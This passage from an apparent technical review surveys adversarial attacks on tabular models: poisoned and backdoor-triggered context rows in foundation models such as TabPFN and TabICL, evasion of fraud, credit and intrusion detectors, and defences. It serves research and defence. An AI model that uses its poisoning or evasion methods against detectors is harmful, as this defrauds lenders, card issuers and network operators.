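Alparslan argues that the foundation models do not make a reasoning error, because a record of an identical case with a known outcome is the closest evidence a single context row can provide, and the model cannot check whether someone forged it. He supports this by observing that predictions moved towards whichever label the copy carried, that more copies had a stronger effect, and that genuine duplicates counteracted the false ones.

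These observations fit the argument but do not establish it. The random forest behaved in much the same way simply because its trees memorise individual rows. A sound inference also has to change the probability by the right amount, which depends on how often identical cases have different outcomes. If one in three applicants with the same details defaults, a single record of a default should have little influence on the prediction for the next such applicant.

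The experiment can't show whether the changes were the right size, because nobody knows the correct probabilities for real tables. The two foundation models, TabICL and TabPFN, each performed about as well on a credit dataset as on one called jannis. Yet one copy flipped 3% of TabICL's predictions and 15% of TabPFN's on the credit data, compared with 72% and 100% on jannis. The difference may be justified if the outcomes in the credit data are noisier. Synthetic tables with known probabilities would allow a direct test.

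Either way, the operator has to protect the source of the labels, because a model that correctly follows its evidence will still follow a false label. According to Alparslan, the insider best placed for the attack is an employee who records past cases and also submits their own application.

### Damage spread across the context

An attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy gains much less from wrong labels. In one test, *A Mechanistic Study* flipped the labels of the most central context rows, those closest on average to the others, and compared TabPFN and TabICL with XGBoost and a multilayer perceptron trained on the same corrupted rows. The table shows the average loss of accuracy on 24 datasets, in percentage points.

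| Corruption | TabPFN | TabICL | XGBoost | Multilayer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels on central rows | 3.9 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| Wrong labels near the boundary | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| A wrongly labelled row at the centre of a class | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Values replaced by their ranks | 8.0 | 10.1 | 7.6 | 4.3 |

A wrongly labelled row often determines the model's prediction for a target when its features exactly match the target's, but it barely changes average accuracy when placed at the centre of a class.

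The researchers interpret the first and last rows of the table as evidence of weaknesses in how the foundation models make predictions, because both lost more accuracy than the multilayer perceptron. XGBoost's results make this interpretation doubtful. XGBoost uses neither a vote over context rows nor class averages, yet it lost the most accuracy when central labels were wrong. Its trees depend only on the order of the values, so a consistent switch to ranks should not affect it, but it lost 7.6 points.

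Nassiri and colleagues also found that scattered wrong labels did little harm at moderate rates. They tested TabPFN and TabICL on CIC-IDS2017, a dataset of normal and malicious network flows, and relabelled malicious context rows as benign. Both models stayed above 99% accuracy with a poison fraction of 10%. At 20%, TabPFN reached 98.9%, while TabICL fell to 88.2% and varied widely between runs.

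### Ten triggered rows among 2,000

A backdoor needs far fewer rows because every poisoned row reinforces the same association. Nassiri and colleagues wrote a trigger into ten of the 2,000 context rows and labelled those rows benign. When they then added the trigger to malicious flows, TabPFN classified 95.9% of them as benign and TabICL classified 99.7% as benign. On N-BaIoT, which contains botnet traffic from internet-connected devices, the rates were 100% and 99.7%.

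With 40 or more triggered rows, both models misclassified every triggered flow in CIC-IDS2017. Accuracy on ordinary flows stayed above 99.8% even when a fifth of the context carried the trigger. Moving the trigger to other columns made little difference, and the success rate never fell below 91.7% on CIC-IDS2017 or 96.7% on N-BaIoT.

The main trigger set the chosen features to ten standard deviations above their average, which a simple range check could catch. The experiment also let the attacker set any feature, without checking whether real traffic could have those values. The results therefore show how quickly a model can pick up a trigger from its context, but they are little evidence of whether an intruder could produce one.

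In the same experiment, Nassiri and colleagues trained XGBoost as a control on the clean version of the 2,000 rows, which did not link the trigger to the benign label. The attack's success rate against it was zero. This shows that the trigger alone did not make XGBoost classify malicious traffic as benign, but not that XGBoost resists poisoned training data. When Pleiter and colleagues put triggers into XGBoost's training data, as described earlier, most of their attacks reached a 100% success rate.

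### Choosing genuine rows without changing them

A more limited attacker might control which rows enter the context but be unable to edit them. Nassiri and colleagues simulated this by favouring genuine, correctly labelled rows that lie close to the opposite class. For each row, they calculated the distance to the nearest row with the other label:

dᵢ = min ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖₂, over all rows j with a different label.

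They filled up to 20% of the context with the rows that had the smallest distances, taking equal numbers from each class, and drew the rest at random.

This had no measurable effect. On CIC-IDS2017, TabPFN's accuracy went from 99.8% to 99.6% and TabICL's from 99.8% to 99.7%, both within the variation between runs. Accuracy did not fall consistently even on the 10% of test rows closest to the opposite class. All the models were almost perfect on these datasets, so the test was easy for the defender.

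Nassiri and colleagues limit their conclusion to this way of choosing rows. An attacker might do better by leaving out every example of one kind of intrusion. Zaro's experiment, described earlier, suggests this could work, because conventional detectors missed many more attacks when their training data contained no examples of the same family. This effect has not been tested for a context. An omission would also be harder to spot than a false label, because every remaining row would be genuine.

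### What random noise reveals about evasion

Attackers can also evade foundation models without tampering with the labelled rows the models read. Nassiri and colleagues ran a form of projected gradient descent on a surrogate model that imitates each target's output probabilities, then submitted the altered rows to the target. They also added random noise of the same maximum size to the original rows and measured how often that changed the prediction.

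The comparison with noise matters most for TabICL on CIC-IDS2017. With a budget of 0.05 standard deviations per feature, the attack changed 35.1 percentage points more predictions than noise did. At 0.5 standard deviations, the difference was only 0.6 points. The attack's high success rate at the larger budget is therefore weak evidence of its quality, because almost any change of that size worked as well. An intruder could benefit from the model's sensitivity to such changes without a surrogate or any queries.

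On N-BaIoT, the pattern reversed. For TabICL, the gap between the attack and noise was 0.1 points at the smallest budget and 51.4 points at the largest. The gap peaked at 54.3 points for TabPFN and 52.0 for XGBoost, so conventional trees were not clearly safer. At the largest budget, the attack changed 64.7% of XGBoost's predictions, while noise changed 26.1%.

The attacker could change every feature, and nothing kept related features consistent, so many of the altered flows may not match any possible traffic. The random noise has the same flaw, so the gap between its success rate and the attack's is a fair measure of how much the attack's direction helps, but the success rates themselves are hard to interpret.

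### Evasion that obeys the rules of the table

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) enforced such rules. It tested models on the LCLD loan, URL and WIDS patient datasets using CAA, which combines gradient steps with evolutionary search, as described earlier. The attacker had full access to the model and its context. The table shows the share of bad loans, phishing addresses or patient deaths that each model identified before and after the attack.

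| Model | LCLD | URL | WIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% → 9.0% | 97.1% → 25.2% | 70.7% → 30.8% |
| TabICL | 59.6% → 10.2% | 96.7% → 20.2% | 75.5% → 30.5% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% → 10.3% | 97.4% → 16.3% | 80.4% → 35.7% |
| Random forest | 64.6% → 27.5% | 95.9% → 48.3% | 49.3% → 11.0% |
| STG | 66.0% → 52.6% | 93.3% → 56.9% | 77.6% → 63.6% |

Djilani and colleagues conclude that foundation models are generally more vulnerable than the best specialised models. This is true when they are compared with STG, the most robust model on every dataset, but XGBoost was about as vulnerable as the foundation models. On LCLD, both TabPFNv2 and XGBoost kept about 15% of their original detections.

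The random forest's 27.5% on LCLD overstates its robustness, because CAA can use only its evolutionary search against trees. When given rows altered to fool VIME, one of the neural networks, the forest caught only 6.5% of the bad loans. This transferred attack was much stronger than the direct one and left the forest below both foundation models. STG still caught 62.1% of the bad loans altered to fool VIME.

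A gradient attack alone would have overstated TabICL's robustness too. TabICL still detected 82.9% of phishing addresses under that attack, but only 20.2% once the search was added. Extending the search from 50 to 200 generations cut both foundation models' robust accuracy on URL by more than half, so even the figures in the table are probably too high.

### Foundation models as targets and surrogates in transfer attacks

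Rows made to fool VIME also fooled the foundation models. On LCLD, TabPFNv2 then detected 9.9% of bad loans and TabICL 8.8%, about the same as when each model was attacked directly. Results varied greatly with the surrogate. When the rows were made to fool STG, both foundation models still detected more than 52% of bad loans.

An attacker can also use a foundation model as the surrogate. This requires labelled rows but no training, so it suits an attacker with little data or computing power. On WIDS, rows made to fool TabICL lowered the random forest's detection of deaths from 49.3% to 27.7% and XGBoost's from 80.4% to 56.7%. On LCLD, VIME was a much better surrogate for attacking both tree ensembles.

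Attackers can download the weights of many foundation models, so the context, meaning the labelled rows, may be the only part of the target they lack. Djilani and colleagues measured the effect of lacking it by giving the surrogate the target's weights but different labelled rows. The table shows TabPFNv2's detection rate under these attacks, where a lower rate means a stronger attack.

| Attacker's context | LCLD | URL | WIDS |
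|---|---|---|---|
| The target's exact context | 9.2% | 25.4% | 30.8% |
| Other rows from the same source | 32.6% | not tested | 35.4% |
| A tenth of the target's context | 46.0% | 62.2% | 36.9% |

This is a rare measurement of how transfer weakens when the attacker has worse data. Keeping the context secret protected the loan model considerably but hardly helped the hospital model. Even on the loan data, an attacker who had other loans from the same source cut detection from 59.6% to 32.6%.

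### Rewriting the context as a defence

A defender can also make use of the model's dependence on its context. Djilani and colleagues propose adversarial in-context learning, which adds attacked rows to the context and leaves the model's weights unchanged:

1. Split the context into five parts.
2. Treat one part as new rows, with the other four as context, and run an evasion attack on it.
3. Put the altered rows back into the context with their correct labels.
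4. Repeat for the other parts, then reshuffle and start again, for up to 20 rounds.

Each round starts from the original rows, so the changes do not build up beyond the budget. The researchers compared this method with adversarial fine-tuning, which changes the weights but not the context. Both methods used CAA to create the training attacks. The table shows detection rates when CAA attacks the finished model.

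| Dataset and model | Original | Fine-tuned weights | Rewritten context |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD, TabPFNv2 | 9.0% | 12.0% | 41.2% |
| LCLD, TabICL | 10.2% | 20.4% | 39.6% |
| URL, TabPFNv2 | 25.2% | 31.2% | 69.4% |
| URL, TabICL | 20.2% | 22.6% | 75.6% |
| WIDS, TabPFNv2 | 30.8% | 31.1% | 51.5% |
| WIDS, TabICL | 30.5% | 32.2% | 54.7% |

Rewriting the context helped in all six cases and usually did little harm to performance on unaltered data. The largest drop was for TabICL on WIDS, where the share of predicted deaths that actually occurred fell from 32.2% to 29.4%. Alparslan's correctly labelled copies suggest that the method works because the context now includes correctly labelled rows that resemble a likely attack, and these move the prediction back toward the correct label.

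The result depends heavily on the attack used to build the new context. Djilani and colleagues built a context for TabPFNv2 using only the faster gradient attack. With that context, the model kept 94.7% of phishing detections against the same attack but 25.9% against CAA, almost the same as with no defence.

Rewriting the foundation models' contexts gave more consistent results across the three datasets than the adversarial training of conventional networks described earlier. On LCLD, the adversarially trained TabTransformer and RLN scored well above either foundation model with a rewritten context, but STG and TabNet caught few or no bad loans.

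The method assumes that nobody has already corrupted the context. It also suits a fixed context better than one that keeps gaining rows, because each new row arrives unaltered and the defender would have to repeat the process to include it.

### Checking and recording the context

False copies need a different defence. Alparslan proposes comparing each new row with the context before predicting and raising an alarm if the context already contains an identical row. This check found every false copy in the experiment. Without an attack, it raised an alarm for 2% of rows on average, but for 29% in a mammography dataset and 19% in a wine dataset, where genuine duplicates are common. An alarm therefore justifies examining a prediction but does not prove an attack.

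An attacker could avoid the check by changing one value slightly. If a change of one euro in income leaves the embedding almost the same, the attack would probably still work. Alparslan did not test how often such near-copies succeed. A wider search for similar rows would catch more near-copies, but in a dense table it would also flag many genuine cases.

Alparslan also recommends giving most staff read-only access to the source of the context and restricting who can change the software that assembles it. For each prediction, the operator should record which rows the model used and where they came from. Without this record, an attacker who deletes a false row after the prediction also removes the evidence, and nobody can reproduce the decision from the application and the model alone.

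## Tests of whether an attack can be carried out and pays

Many of the evasion attacks described so far edit the row a classifier receives, but a fraudster cannot directly set the values in most of that row's columns. For example, "average payment over the last 30 days" changes only when somebody makes payments. Some researchers therefore change the raw records instead of the finished row, or estimate what each change would cost. Under these tests, some apparent attacks prove impossible, while others change far more of the row than a typical perturbation budget allows.

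### From actions to columns

Suppose a detector blocks any payment of more than five times the card's average over the previous 30 days. A stolen card has ten recent payments averaging 60 euros, and the thief wants to spend 900. An attack that edits the data row directly would change the average to 180. In practice, the thief would first have to make ten payments of 300 euros, since (600 + 3,000)/20 = 180, and the cardholder might notice any of them.

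*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* formalizes the difference between feature-space and problem-space attacks. A feature-space attack chooses a new row x′, while a problem-space attack chooses a sequence of actions T to apply to a real object z. In the second case, the model receives φ(T(z)), where φ converts objects into rows. The attacker wants the shortest sequence that produces the desired label and leaves the object working.

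### Feedzai's attack propagation

Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, studied this problem at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. Their method changes a raw payment and then updates the features derived from it, in four steps:

1. Change categories and locations, keeping related fields consistent.
2. Shift the time of the payment, and update the features that depend on it.
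3. Change the amount, and update the sums and averages that include it.
4. Replace the card, and reset the features that describe its history.

Some updates can be calculated exactly. For example, if a card's payments in the last hour total 1,200 and the attacker cuts the current payment from 100 to 50, the new total is 1,150. Updates are harder to calculate when the attacker changes the payment's time, because other payments may enter or leave the window. For features that cover many payments, such as a large shop's monthly total, the method looks up the average value at the new time. For features that cover few payments, it uses a regression model trained on examples with exactly recomputed values. The researchers discarded features that these models estimated poorly.

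The researchers also gave each change a cost, based partly on interviews with fraud experts. Changing the network details costs 3 points, changing the location 4, shifting the time up to 18, changing the amount up to 26, and switching to a completely different card 49. They describe these values as illustrative.

The experiment used a boosted tree ensemble and about 34 million online card payments, 1.2% of them fraudulent. The simplest attack tried 500 random combinations of changes on each fraud and succeeded if any of them evaded the classifier. Its success rate ranged from about 20% to 80%, depending on the cost limit. Replacing the card was especially effective. A fraudster with several stolen cards can do this in a single action, but it changes many columns at once, so a small L0 budget would rule it out.

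Melo and colleagues then trained the detector on frauds altered by the attacks. They measured the area under the ROC curve up to a false-alarm rate of 1%, because an issuer cannot investigate many more alarms than that. Without the extra training, moderate attacks cut this measure by about 30%, and the most aggressive attacks reduced the detector to random guessing. This adversarial training prevented most of the damage but lowered performance on unaltered payments by 4% to 7%.

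The experiment used stored data. An issuer could block a real card long before the 500th trial payment, so the results are better evidence of which changes a detector is sensitive to than of how often fraudsters would succeed.

### Replacing distance with cost and gain

Melo and colleagues limit the attacker's total cost but do not compare it with what a particular fraud would earn. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, make that comparison. If c(x, x′) is the cost of turning row x into x′ and g(x′) is the gain from getting x′ past the classifier, the attacker's profit, or utility, is

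u = g(x′) − c(x, x′).

The attacker goes ahead only if x′ is feasible, receives the desired label and yields a profit of at least τ, the smallest profit worth the effort.

Suppose a fraudulent payment would gain 100 euros. An attack that costs 40 euros makes a profit of 60, while one that costs 120 loses 20, even if the more expensive attack changes one column slightly and the cheaper one changes five columns a lot. But if the 40-euro attack works only 30% of the time, its expected gain is 30 euros, so the fraudster loses 10 euros on average.

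When the attacker cannot change the gain, the profit condition becomes c(x, x′) ≤ g(x) − τ. Each row then has its own budget, whereas a fixed perturbation budget sets the same limit for every row. At τ = 0, a fraudster would spend up to 20 euros to disguise a 20-euro payment and up to 2,000 euros to disguise a 2,000-euro payment.

Costs can also follow rules that no standard distance captures. Kireev and colleagues model a practice called credit piggybacking, in which a borrower pays to share the account of someone with an excellent credit record. They assume that each payment of 10,000 dollars moves the borrower's score halfway to the maximum of 1. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 therefore costs the same as going from 0.9 to 0.95, although the change is five times as large. The general formula is

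cost = 10,000 · log₂((1 − x)/(1 − x′)),

where x and x′ are the old and new scores. The researchers do not claim that credit agencies really calculate scores this way.

### Searching for a cheap route

Kireev and colleagues search for profitable attacks by treating every feasible row as a point in a network. A link joins two rows that differ in one feature, and its length is the cost of that change. An attack is a route from the original row to one with the desired label. Continuous features take values from a fixed grid, so the search can miss a cheaper row between grid points.

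Uniform-cost search explores rows in order of their total cost and stops at the first one that fools the classifier. On the chosen grid, this is always the cheapest successful attack, but finding it can take a long time. The researchers' faster method, Universal Greedy, repeatedly makes the change with the largest value of

(rise in the score for the desired label) / (cost of the change).

In the card-payment data, the attacker can change the device type for 0.10 dollars, the email domain for 0.20 and the card type for 20. If these changes would raise the score for "legitimate" by 0.05, 0.06 and 0.40, the gains per dollar are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.02. The search changes the device type first, although changing the card type would raise the score most. If the payment is still classified as fraudulent, the search recalculates the gains and chooses again.

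Across all three models tested, the greedy attacks cost 80% more on average than the cheapest possible attacks. The median attack cost the minimum, but a few cost over 100 times as much. Against TabNet, they cost only 3% more on average. Universal Greedy also succeeded more often, and with cheaper attacks, than a version of projected gradient descent adapted to the same costs.

The table shows its success rate on two datasets, averaged over logistic regression, XGBoost and TabNet.

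| Dataset | Smaller fixed budget | Larger fixed budget | Cost no higher than gain | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | 45.3% ($10) | 56.6% ($30) | 56.2% | 68.2% |
| Twitter bots | 80.2% ($1,000) | 85.4% ($10,000) | 21.6% | 87.0% |

Most of the bot accounts that could evade detection were not worth the expense, so the bot detectors look extremely vulnerable only when the cost of the attack is ignored. This result depends on an arbitrary price, because the researchers set each account's value in dollars equal to its number of followers.

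The other estimates of gain are also rough. For card fraud, the gain is the full amount of the payment, and the costs leave out failed attempts. For home loans, the gain is the full amount borrowed, which makes sense only for a borrower who never intends to repay. On these assumptions, the average successful attack on the card data earned about $10 to $125, depending on the model. The method also treats the changeable features as independent, so, unlike Feedzai's, it does not update derived features when the features they depend on change.

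### Defending the rows worth attacking

The same budgets can guide adversarial training. Kireev and colleagues compared training that assumes one cost limit for every row with training that bases each row's limit on the attacker's gain from that row. The second approach reduced the attacker's profit more for the same loss of accuracy. On the home loans, training with a single limit gave little protection against an attacker who cares about profit, because large loans justify spending much more than that limit allows. One single-limit setting increased that attacker's profit.

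A much simpler defence is to remove every feature the attacker can change. This lowered accuracy on the Twitter data from 77.5% to only 77.3%, so the researchers saw no need for adversarial training there. Accuracy fell by seven percentage points on card payments, and from 68.0% to 55.6% on home loans, which is not far above random guessing.

Kireev and colleagues count any feasible change that pays as an attack, even if it changes the row's true label. In their review, Dyrmishi and colleagues treat preserving a row's meaning as a separate test. They point out that changing "employed" to "unemployed" alters just one column but makes the applicant a greater risk, so a lender would be right to refuse the loan. Without a test of meaning, a borrower who repays a debt to get approved counts as an attacker, although the lender has no reason to prevent the repayment.

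### Overdraft requests at a Luxembourg bank

*Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2020) tested a model that BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg, had built to decide on overdrafts. When a payment would take an account below zero, the model, a random forest of 500 trees, either approves the overdraft or recommends that an employee reject it. The attacker could change 16 of the model's 46 features, but not the bank's own risk rating or any feature calculated from past activity.

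Three standard attacks fooled the model on some requests, but none of the altered requests obeyed the bank's rules. An attack designed for decision trees fooled the model on 74.9% of requests, and two gradient attacks on a surrogate network fooled it on 17.3% and 80.0%. A version of the tree attack adapted to respect the rules never produced a request that was both valid and wrongly approved.

The researchers then built CoEvA2, an evolutionary search and a forerunner of the MOEVA attack described earlier. It gives each candidate a total penalty, with weights based on the bank's priorities:

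- 1,000 for breaking rules
- 100 for requesting a small overdraft
- 2 for a high probability of rejection
- 1 for distance from the original request

The researchers ran the search on 4,000 requests that the model had correctly rejected. For 8.45% of them, the search found at least one valid version worth more than 1,000 currency units that the model approved. When the researchers removed the penalty for small overdrafts, the search found valid, wrongly approved versions of 18.8% of the requests, but none was worth more than 1,000 units. Ignoring the amounts would therefore have more than doubled the reported success rate, even though none of these overdrafts was large enough to concern the bank.

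The whole experiment ran on the bank's server with its real model and past requests, and the bank checked many of the results. Nobody submitted an altered request as a customer. For each request, the search tried roughly 200,000 new candidates and compared them using the model's scores, which no customer could do. But a patient customer could change some of the fixed features by moving money in and out of the account for a few months. The 8.45% could therefore overestimate or underestimate the real risk.

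After the researchers retrained the forest on 4,000 of the successful requests, CoEvA2 failed on all 4,000 new starting requests. This shows protection against the same search with the same settings, but a different attack might still succeed. The researchers recommended running the retrained model beside the original and treating an overdraft that only the original approves as a likely attack. In a later doctoral thesis, Simonetto applied newer defences to a case from the same bank.

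### Changing packets instead of flow statistics

Zaro found that attacks that edit a network flow's statistics separately usually make them arithmetically inconsistent. *PLAA* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by changing one packet at a time and recalculating the statistics from the packets.

For each packet, the attack can lengthen the header, add bytes to the contents, add flags or change the delay before sending. It never removes the original contents or flags, because an attack such as password guessing needs them. A neural network learns which changes to make by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards. It earns a reward when the detector's output moves towards "benign" and loses reward for adding too many bytes or changing the attack's original speed too much.

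You et al. tested five kinds of malicious traffic against six detectors. On average, 92.78% of the flows that a detector had originally caught got past it. Even the random forests missed 88% to 93%, whereas Zaro's solver had proved that almost no attack flow could evade a random forest within a fixed budget. The experiments used different models and data, but the results may also differ partly because changing packets can alter features that Zaro held fixed, and because PLAA doesn't strictly limit the size of a change.

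The flows are more realistic than edited statistics, but it is less clear that they still do harm. A slow denial-of-service attack ties up a web server by sending data at a very low rate, and added bytes raise that rate. In the tests, the rate of these attacks changed by 33% to 63% on average, depending on the detector. For password guessing, the change was 40% to 76%, and the researchers suggest that slowing down helped the attack evade detection. Guessing at half speed still works but takes twice as long, and the reported success rate does not account for the extra time.

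The researchers used stored traffic and did not send the altered packets to a server, so the tests don't show whether the packets would still have tried the passwords or tied up the server. A real flow also contains the server's replies, which an intruder cannot lengthen directly. During the attack, the neural network takes the detector's features as input and learns from the detector's probabilities, although You et al. say that the attacker does not know which features the detector uses. An intruder without this information would need a good surrogate.

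### Training on cheap, unrealistic examples

Realistic attacks are slow to run, so training a model against them takes a long time. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* therefore tests whether training on examples that are quick to generate but impossible in practice can protect a model against realistic ones. In its malware experiment, a realistic example took 45 seconds to generate and an unrealistic one took 0.002 seconds.

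The table shows robust accuracy against a realistic attack after three kinds of training. The botnet and malware models use tabular data, and the tweets are included as a text comparison.

| Task | Realistic attack | Ordinary training | Unrealistic examples | Realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
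| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

For botnet traffic, training on examples from plain projected gradient descent protected the classifier as well as training on examples from FENCE, although none of the former satisfied the constraints of the data. The two attacks changed the rows in similar directions, and both relied mainly on the number of bytes sent from port 443, which web servers use for encrypted traffic. A model that learned not to rely on this feature could resist both attacks.

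The perfect score may not carry over to other kinds of attack, because FENCE is gradient-based. On similar botnet data, as described earlier, evolutionary search fooled networks that a gradient attack could not. The experiment did not test the retrained botnet models against evolutionary search. FENCE also changes features rather than packets, and the experiment did not send the corresponding traffic.

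The malware experiment came closest to carrying out an attack. AIMED alters Windows program files, and the researchers ran each altered file in a sandbox, an isolated test machine, to check that it still worked. Training on unrealistic examples gave almost no protection against these files, and increasing the number of examples from 1,500 to 6,000 did not help. Training on examples from an evolutionary attack did not help either, leaving robust accuracy at 75.8%. Those examples obeyed every listed constraint, but that was not enough to make them resemble working malware.

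AIMED moved files much further than the low-compute attacks did, and in quite different directions. The researchers divided the distance each attack moved a file by the distance from that file to the nearest harmless one that the model classified correctly. This ratio averaged 42 for AIMED and at most 0.02 for the others. The low-compute examples were both unrealistic and very close to the originals, so the experiment can't show which property made them useless for training. Larger unrealistic changes might have worked better.

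A defender can check whether adversarial examples that take little compute to generate are likely to help by comparing them with a small set of realistic attacks, perhaps from past incidents. The comparison covers which features each kind of attack changes, in which direction and by how much. If the two kinds differ greatly on all three, generating more of the low-compute examples probably won't help.

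### A cautious worst case, or attacks nobody could make

The main argument for feature-space attacks is caution. Someone who can edit any column can produce every row that a real attacker could produce within the same budget, and others. A model that withstands this stronger attacker should also withstand the real one, even if its owner has misjudged which columns are safe or has not predicted every trick a fraudster might use.

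The overdraft experiment is the best evidence for the opposing view. A bank can't learn anything about its losses from an 80% success rate if none of the successful attacks is a valid request. The figure could also do harm if the bank responded by removing useful features or accepting more errors on honest customers.

The argument from caution also depends on two conditions that experiments often fail to meet. The budget must be large enough to include the real attack, and the search must find an evading row if one exists. A small-budget test would miss a fraudster who switches cards, which changes many columns at once, and it would miss AIMED's malware, which lay far outside the region that the low-compute attacks explored. Only an exact method, such as the solvers used on tree ensembles, is certain to meet the second condition.

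Feature-space attacks are most useful for finding columns on which a model relies too heavily. To estimate losses, the model's owner has to start from actions an attacker could take, recompute the row after each one, and subtract the action's cost from the attacker's gain. For a card issuer, these actions should include using another stolen card, even though that change is very large in the feature space.

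## Comparisons of tables with images and text

Many of the attacks described so far come from image research. In the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues, 13 of the 19 gradient attacks on tables adapt an image method. These methods assume that inputs are continuous numbers on one scale, that a small change preserves the meaning, and that the attacker can alter any part of the input. All of this is roughly true of a digital photograph, but much of it is false for a loan application, and some of it is also false for text.

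### Continuous inputs on one scale

Pixel values in an ordinary image file are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a change of 5 is the same size in every pixel. The steps are also small enough for an attack to treat the values as continuous. Text has no such scale, because it is a sequence of words or characters, with nothing halfway between two words.

Each column in a table has its own scale. Mathov, Levy and colleagues (2020) studied tables of home loans, intensive-care patients and Airbnb listings in *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal*. The gap between the smallest and largest values was about 1,000 for the listings, 100,000 for the patients and a billion for the loans.

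The unit of measurement alone can determine which change counts as the smallest. Suppose a lender's model would approve a refused applicant who had either 1,500 euros more income or two fewer open accounts. The income change is numerically larger than the account change if income is recorded in euros (1,500 against 2), but smaller if it is recorded in thousands of euros (1.5 against 2).

| Unit of income | Size of income change | Size of accounts change | Smaller change |
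|---|---|---|---|
| Euros | 1,500 | 2 | Accounts |
| Thousands of euros | 1.5 | 2 | Income |

An attack that minimises distance would close accounts if income is measured in euros, but raise income if it is measured in thousands of euros, although the applicant and the decision are the same. A fixed distance budget of 2 is just as arbitrary, since it allows 2 euros of extra income with the first unit and 2,000 with the second.

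Dividing each column by its range removes the effect of the unit, but one extreme row can then set the scale. If incomes run from 0 to 150,000 euros, a raise of 1,500 euros is 0.01 of the range. If one applicant earns 15 million, the same raise is only 0.0001 of the range. Images don't have this problem because the file format fixes the range of pixel values in advance.

### Small changes and meaning

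For images, limiting the distance between the original and the altered picture is a reasonable substitute for checking that the meaning is unchanged. If no pixel changes much, a picture of a cat still shows a cat. But the substitute is imperfect. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, cite evidence that a rotated picture can be far from the original by these distance measures, and that a picture with a different meaning can be close.

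Distance is a worse guide for text, where adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. It can fail for tables in the same way. Changing "employed" to "unemployed" has an L0 distance of 1, the smallest possible for any change, yet a lender may be right to refuse the loan because of it. An evaluation that assumes the true label has stayed the same would count the refusal as a successful attack.

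A large distance can also reflect a very small change. Moving a payment from 23:59 to 00:01 changes the hour column from 23 to 0, its entire range, although the times are two minutes apart.

### What a person would notice

*Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference between images and tables with a photograph of a sleeping koala and a diabetes record. FGSM changes the model's prediction for both. The altered photograph looks the same as the original, but anyone comparing the two diabetes records can see that the numbers have changed.

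The researchers propose seven properties for judging how noticeable a change is. Three of them, immutability, feasibility and feature interdependency, largely match the mutability, structural and relation constraints, and checking them requires knowledge of the data. The other four have formulas:

- Proximity is the distance from the original row.
- Sparsity is the number of changed features.
- Sensitivity divides each change by the feature's standard deviation and adds up the results, so a shift in a feature that rarely varies counts for more.
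- Deviation measures how unusual the change is, given how the features vary together.

The Mahalanobis distance measures deviation. Suppose income and spending have a correlation of 0.9. Raising both by one standard deviation gives a Mahalanobis distance of about 1.0, while raising income and lowering spending by the same amounts gives about 4.5. The ordinary L2 distance is √2 in both cases. The second change is more suspicious because people who earn more usually spend more.

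Without constraints, attacks can produce absurd rows. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, DeepFool turned an 80-year-old man with no prior offences into an 18-year-old with 38. It also changed his recorded race, but left his age category at "greater than 45". Against a neural network trained on census data, DeepFool changed race in 10% of rows and marital status in 17%.

FGSM and PGD never changed these features, but only because their budget of 0.3 is too small to switch a one-hot encoded category.

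### Measuring success and imperceptibility together

In *TabAttackBench*, He, Ouyang and colleagues ran five white-box image attacks against logistic regression and three neural networks on 11 datasets to see whether attacks can be both effective and hard to notice. The table shows some of their results for TabTransformer on COMPAS. C&W, named after Carlini and Wagner, searches for an altered input that gets a wrong label while staying close to the original.

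| Attack | Wrong predictions | Rows flagged as outliers | Average L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 37.2% | 78.0% | 0.72 |
| FGSM | 98.2% | 100.0% | 0.66 |
| PGD | 99.9% | 100.0% | 1.06 |
| C&W | 42.6% | 9.1% | 0.01 |
| DeepFool | 99.9% | 23.8% | 0.13 |

The first column appears to include rows that the model already misclassified. On a software-defect dataset, C&W barely changed logistic regression's inputs but still had a success rate of 19.25%, exactly the model's error rate without an attack. TabTransformer misclassifies 29.5% of COMPAS rows without an attack, so C&W added only about 13 percentage points to its error rate.

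FGSM and PGD push features towards the edge of the perturbation budget, which moves most rows away from the genuine data. DeepFool stops soon after crossing the decision boundary, and the researchers rank it best at combining success with imperceptibility. However, their ranking leaves out the three properties that require knowledge of the data, and DeepFool was the attack that changed the 80-year-old's age to 18.

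The combined imperceptibility score is also unreliable. A low score is meant to indicate that a change is hard to notice. The score is a harmonic mean of the four measured properties, so one very low value can pull it down. On the census data, FGSM turned 97% of the rows given to an FT-Transformer into outliers, compared with 20% for random noise, but FGSM got the better score because it changed less than 5% of the encoded columns.

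In the benchmark, He and colleagues report that PGD was the only attack that consistently changed categorical features, which they attribute to its projection step. Its random starting point is a more likely explanation. Most one-hot columns hold 0, so restoring the valid range would cancel random decreases and keep random increases, which make up about half of the changes. Random noise alone changed 52% of the columns in the census table, almost the same share as PGD changed against the neural networks. With a budget of 0.3, these changes were too small to switch a category.

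Some attacks are designed to avoid outliers. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each row into a short list of continuous numbers and rebuilds the row from them. The attack changes the compressed numbers, so the rebuilt row tends to resemble genuine rows. In tests on six datasets, this produced substantially fewer outliers than FGSM and PGD. The attack depends on how accurately the network rebuilds rows. A typical-looking row may also still contain a change the attacker couldn't make.

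### Gradients and the freedom to change any part

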